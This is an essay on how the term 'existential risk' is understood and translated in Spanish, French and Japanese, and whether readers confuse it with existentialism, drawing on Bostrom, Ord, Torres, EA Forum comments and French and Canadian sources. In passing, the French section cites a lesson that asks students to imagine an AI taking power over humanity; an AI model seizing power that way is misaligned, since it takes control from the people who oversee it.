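A Spanish speaker who has never heard of Bostrom may connect *riesgo existencial* with the existentialist philosophers. The entry *existentialisme* from Quebec's language office, the Office québécois de la langue française, defines existentialism as the doctrine that every human being is free and is responsible for giving meaning to their own life. It lists Søren Kierkegaard as the founder and Martin Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir and Albert Camus as the main figures. Gabriel Marcel introduced the label only in 1943, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it has never referred to a coherent system. The movement's analyses of anxiety and self-realization also influenced psychotherapy, which may be how some of its vocabulary reached people who have never read Heidegger.

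The English adjective *existential* is much older than existentialism. Merriam-Webster dates it to 1656, in the plain sense of "relating to existence". In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, writers also used it to translate Danish and German words, including Kierkegaard's *existentiel*. According to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Existential*, mid-twentieth-century philosophers and writers complicated what had been a simple word. Bostrom uses it in the simple sense, but most of his readers have seen both.

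### How the misreading works

Someone who comes across *riesgo existencial* on a website that doesn't explain it may well know the adjective best from *crisis existencial* and *angustia existencial* ("existential anguish"), which are about the meaning of a person's life. If the reader carries this sense over to *riesgo*, a *riesgo existencial* becomes the risk of falling into such a crisis, which need not involve any deaths. An organisation that works to reduce *riesgo existencial* might then seem to offer some kind of counselling.

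Readers who took *riesgo existencial* to mean a risk to life's meaning would soon see their mistake if the examples were asteroids and supervolcanoes. The mistake is harder to notice with AI, because people also worry that machines will leave them without work or a purpose, so "AI poses an existential risk" makes sense on either reading. The press usually adds *para la humanidad* ("to humanity"), which shows that the risk is collective but doesn't quite rule out a collective loss of meaning.

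Even Ord's definition, "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", might not help, because it is fairly close to the existentialist interest in self-realization. A reader who expects a text about fulfilment could take it to mean that humanity fails to become what it should have been. That reading is partly right, since Bostrom counts futures in which people survive but badly misuse what they have as existential risks. But it leaves out extinction, the part of the concept that most people learn first.

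The two subjects also overlap. *Existential Health Care Ethics* (Kellis, 2025) introduces an issue of the American Medical Association's ethics journal on human extinction, and quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition. It also describes how the prospect of heat death, the slow running-down of the universe, has long led people to think that life is meaningless, a view the philosopher Hans Jonas called "cosmic nihilism" in 1952. A text about extinction may therefore also discuss lost meaning, and a reader who already thought "existential risk" referred to existentialism could find some support for that there.

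### The evidence that readers are confused

In the same issue of the journal, Torres (2025), in *Cuatro conceptos clave en la ética existencial del cuidado de la salud*, warns that *existencial* there refers to "lo relacionado con la existencia" ("what relates to existence") and not to existentialism. The same sentence appears in the English original, Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), so the warning is not meant for Spanish speakers in particular. The Spanish version is slightly weaker, because *más que* can mean "more than" as well as "rather than".

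The warning is also about a different phrase, "existential ethics", which Torres is introducing as the study of whether and why human extinction would be bad or wrong. *Ética existencial* is much more likely to cause this confusion than *riesgo existencial*, because ethics is a branch of philosophy and the phrase could easily refer to the ethics of Sartre or Beauvoir. Torres later uses *riesgo existencial* in quotation marks, with no further warning, in a sentence explaining that even a very unlikely extinction scenario can carry a large risk if risk means probability multiplied by consequences. A reader who has got that far is unlikely to think the phrase refers to a personal crisis.

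The EA Forum has more direct testimony, though about the English term. *Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had proposed a definition of existential risk based on expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability, and had coined "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good happening. On 10 January 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked forum members whether increasing such hope would be a useful goal, in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015).

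Two of the comments were about the wording. On 11 January someone objected that "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of "existential despair" and could add to an "already common confusion". Cotton-Barratt seems to have replied in the same thread, where he thanked a "Ryan" and admitted that he hadn't spotted the problem, but didn't think it was serious enough to rule out the term. The next day another commenter, whose identity is unclear, recalled finding Bostrom's phrase "overly philosophical because it sounded like a concept in existentialism", and would have preferred "astronomical risks" but thought it was probably too late to change.

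"Existential hope" is a good test of the idea that the noun decides how people understand the adjective. People feel hope, as they feel despair or anguish, so the phrase suggests a state of mind even to readers who know what "existential risk" means. The Spanish *esperanza existencial* would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree than *riesgo existencial*.

The comments are good evidence that the confusion happens, but poor evidence of how often it does. The first commenter calls it common without saying how they knew, and the second describes a first impression that later went away. Both wrote in English, so their experience applies to Spanish only because the two languages use the adjective in much the same way.

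Some Spanish usage points in the other direction. The reporters who replaced Türk's *riesgo existencial* with *amenaza existencial* seem to have taken it as a danger to humanity's survival, but they had the rest of his speech for context and write about such topics for a living. Torres's warning and the forum comments don't establish how other Spanish speakers understand the phrase. A researcher could test this by showing people the phrase alone, asking what would happen if the risk came true, and then repeating the question with *para la humanidad* added.

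Two other complaints about the English word have nothing to do with existentialism, so a translator would still face them after removing every echo of Sartre. Grammarphobia (2015), a blog on English usage, noted that many people use "existential" just to sound urgent or dramatic, and found "existential struggle" applied to jazz, shipping and parenting. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the name leads to too narrow a focus and suggests dividing the category into risks of extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing.

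### Should the field take existentialism more seriously?

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), makes almost the opposite complaint, that people who use the term don't hear existentialism in it. Schuster and Woods report that they have not seen a single interview or essay from the field that discusses what "existential" means. They write that researchers use the word as a simple label for anything that puts the whole of human existence in crisis.

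Existentialism belongs to "continental" philosophy, the mainly French and German tradition, while Bostrom and his colleagues belong to the "analytic" tradition of the English-speaking world, and philosophers in the two traditions have long ignored each other. Schuster and Woods don't accept this as an excuse, because they expect a field that calls itself interdisciplinary to examine its own central concept.

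Schuster and Woods's main argument is about the future Bostrom wants. They describe existential thought as beginning with a living, embodied person who will die and whose life has no guaranteed meaning. The person has to make that meaning while vulnerable to harm and loss. They take from Heidegger the idea that care, for oneself and others, is part of what a person is and is bound up with mortality. Bostrom treats mortality as a problem to solve. He hopes that humanity will reach "technological maturity" and eventually become posthuman, with abilities far beyond ours. Schuster and Woods conclude that his long-term plan would "de-existentialize the human" by removing the vulnerability that existentialists put at the centre of human life.

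Existentialism and human extinction are connected by more than vocabulary, because early existential thinkers had extinction in mind. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), Kierkegaard imagined human generations replacing one another like the leaves of a forest, with oblivion waiting for all of them, and looked to faith for an answer. In an essay drafted in 1873, Friedrich Nietzsche told of "clever beasts" who invented knowledge and died when their star cooled.

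The chapter presents the opposing view of the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as unchangeable facts. He sees no principle that forbids changing them if technology makes it possible. Schuster and Woods answer that no principle requires doing so either, and that the power to remake the human condition would also be a power to destroy everything on the planet.

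A defender of the term could reply that a technical term means whatever its definition says. In physics, for example, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no "work" on it, and people don't criticise physicists for ignoring the word's other meanings. Bostrom defined "existential risk" when he introduced it, using a sense of the adjective that is centuries older than existentialism. Writers in the field could replace the phrase with "x-risk" everywhere without changing their arguments.

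This reply answers the charge that the field misuses the word, but it doesn't help people who see the word without the definition, as newspaper readers usually do. It also doesn't answer the argument about the future, because whether a world without death or vulnerability would be worse than ours doesn't depend on what Bostrom called his subject.

Schuster and Woods make a reasonable case that the field missed an obvious discussion, and that people can disagree about whether a posthuman future would fulfil humanity's potential or destroy it. But they don't show that anyone has misunderstood the term. Their claim that the field has been silent needs a small qualification, because Ord discusses one aspect of the adjective in *The Precipice*. He considers many claims of an "existential threat" to a country exaggerated, and insists on keeping "existential risk" for threats to humanity as a whole.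 He is discussing whose existence is at risk, though, rather than existentialism.

### French

French seems the most likely language for the confusion, since Marcel, Sartre, Beauvoir and Camus all wrote in it. The Office québécois de la langue française, in its entry *existentiel*, labels the adjective as a term of philosophy and psychology and defines it as relating to existence and "à l'expérience humaine de l'existence" ("to the human experience of existence"). The second part of that definition does not fit an existential risk such as a meteorite that kills everyone before they notice it very well. But the entry covers only the adjective, and the labels show the fields in which the office treats the word without ruling out its use in others.

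The researcher Jean-Paul Vanderlinden uses *risque existentiel* in the technical sense in an undated lesson for the Université de Bordeaux, *Anthropocène et risque existentiel*. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans have reshaped the Earth.) He begins by asking students to imagine a meteorite that destroys the planet, an AI that takes power over us, and a permanent return to "l'âge des cavernes" ("the age of caves"). The last example introduces students, within the first few minutes, to the less familiar kind of existential risk, in which people survive.

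Vanderlinden's definition refers to the "perte d'une grande partie de la valeur attendue" ("loss of a large part of the expected value"), which closely resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's approach. The people concerned can decide what they value, whether that is biological life, technological progress, happiness or the relief of pain. The risk must be global and *pangénérationnel*, meaning that it affects all generations to come. He uses a separate term, *aléas existentiels* ("existential hazards"), for the dangers themselves, such as a nuclear winter.

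Towards the end of the lesson, Vanderlinden points out that the dangers of the Anthropocene are slow and undramatic, and that humanity may well outlast them. He concedes that they may not be existential from a very long-term point of view, but still calls them existential risks and thinks the best reason to fight them is the suffering they cause. This shifts the emphasis from what humanity would lose to what people would go through, which is closer to the sense of "existential" in *crise existentielle*.

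A conference paper that he wrote with three others, *Existential risk as a salient concept for transition studies* (Salmon, Vanderlinden and colleagues, 2023), goes much further. It argues that large social or environmental changes can threaten a person's "way of being in the world". It focuses on non-material losses that last for generations, such as the loss of a place or the devastation of a culture. Its example is Métabief, a French ski resort that is switching to activities that don't need snow. This change puts nobody there in danger of extinction and would not affect the rest of humanity.

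Readers of Heidegger will recognise the phrase "being in the world", and the paper treats existence as something people live through. The four researchers know the literature on existential risk and say they want to combine it with the study of transitions, so this is not a misreading. The wider sense doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the French adjective, since the abstract is in English, with the title also given in French.

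The third French text is *Risques existentiels mondiaux* (2023), by Horizons de politiques Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre. Its summary defines existential risks as phenomena that could destroy all human life or permanently limit humanity's development, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The main text is more cautious, defining them by the destruction of all human life and adding that some people also include irreparable harm to civilisation. The centre notes that the document does not necessarily represent the government's view.

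The title adds *mondiaux* ("global"), which is redundant by Bostrom's definition but makes it clear to newcomers that the text is not about a personal crisis. The wording probably did not originate in French. The document calls runaway climate change a "fugue", a word French speakers use for a teenager running away from home, and this looks very much like a literal translation from English. *Risques existentiels* may be one too.

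| French source | What is at risk | Scale | A case in which people survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Université de Bordeaux | Humanity's potential | The whole planet and all later generations | A permanent return to the caves |
| Horizons de politiques Canada | Human life or humanity's development | The whole planet | A permanent limit on development |
| Salmon and colleagues | A way of being in the world | One community, over generations | A ski resort that can no longer rely on snow |

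On this evidence, French differs from Spanish only in spelling. As in Spanish, the adjective follows the noun and agrees with it in the plural, as *risques existentiels* shows. It also covers both a personal crisis and a threat to survival. Existentialism is probably better known in France than in most Spanish-speaking countries, which might make the association stronger, but Vanderlinden's lesson and the Canadian document both use the term without a warning about this association.

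### Two words in Japanese

Japanese translators can choose between two words, a choice that Spanish and French translators don't have. The word 存亡 (*sonbō*) combines a character for existing with one for perishing and means roughly "survival or ruin". Philosophers use the other word, 実存 (*jitsuzon*), for existence in the existentialist sense, and it forms the first part of 実存主義, "existentialism".

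A Japanese translation of the second chapter of *The Precipice*, made with Ord's permission for an introductory course on effective altruism, uses 存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*) for "existential risk". Readers are unlikely to take that for a crisis of meaning. But the term suggests only survival, so it doesn't quite fit Ord's example of a permanent totalitarian state, in which humanity lives on. The translators rely on his definitions to cover such cases, and put the English terms in brackets beside them.

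Other writers use the existentialists' word. *実存的リスク*, an undated page of personal notes, uses *jitsuzon* in its title for the concept from effective altruism. Although this word is more open to confusion, the notes correctly describe the risk as the destruction of life's long-term potential, and they list human extinction, nuclear war and extreme climate change.
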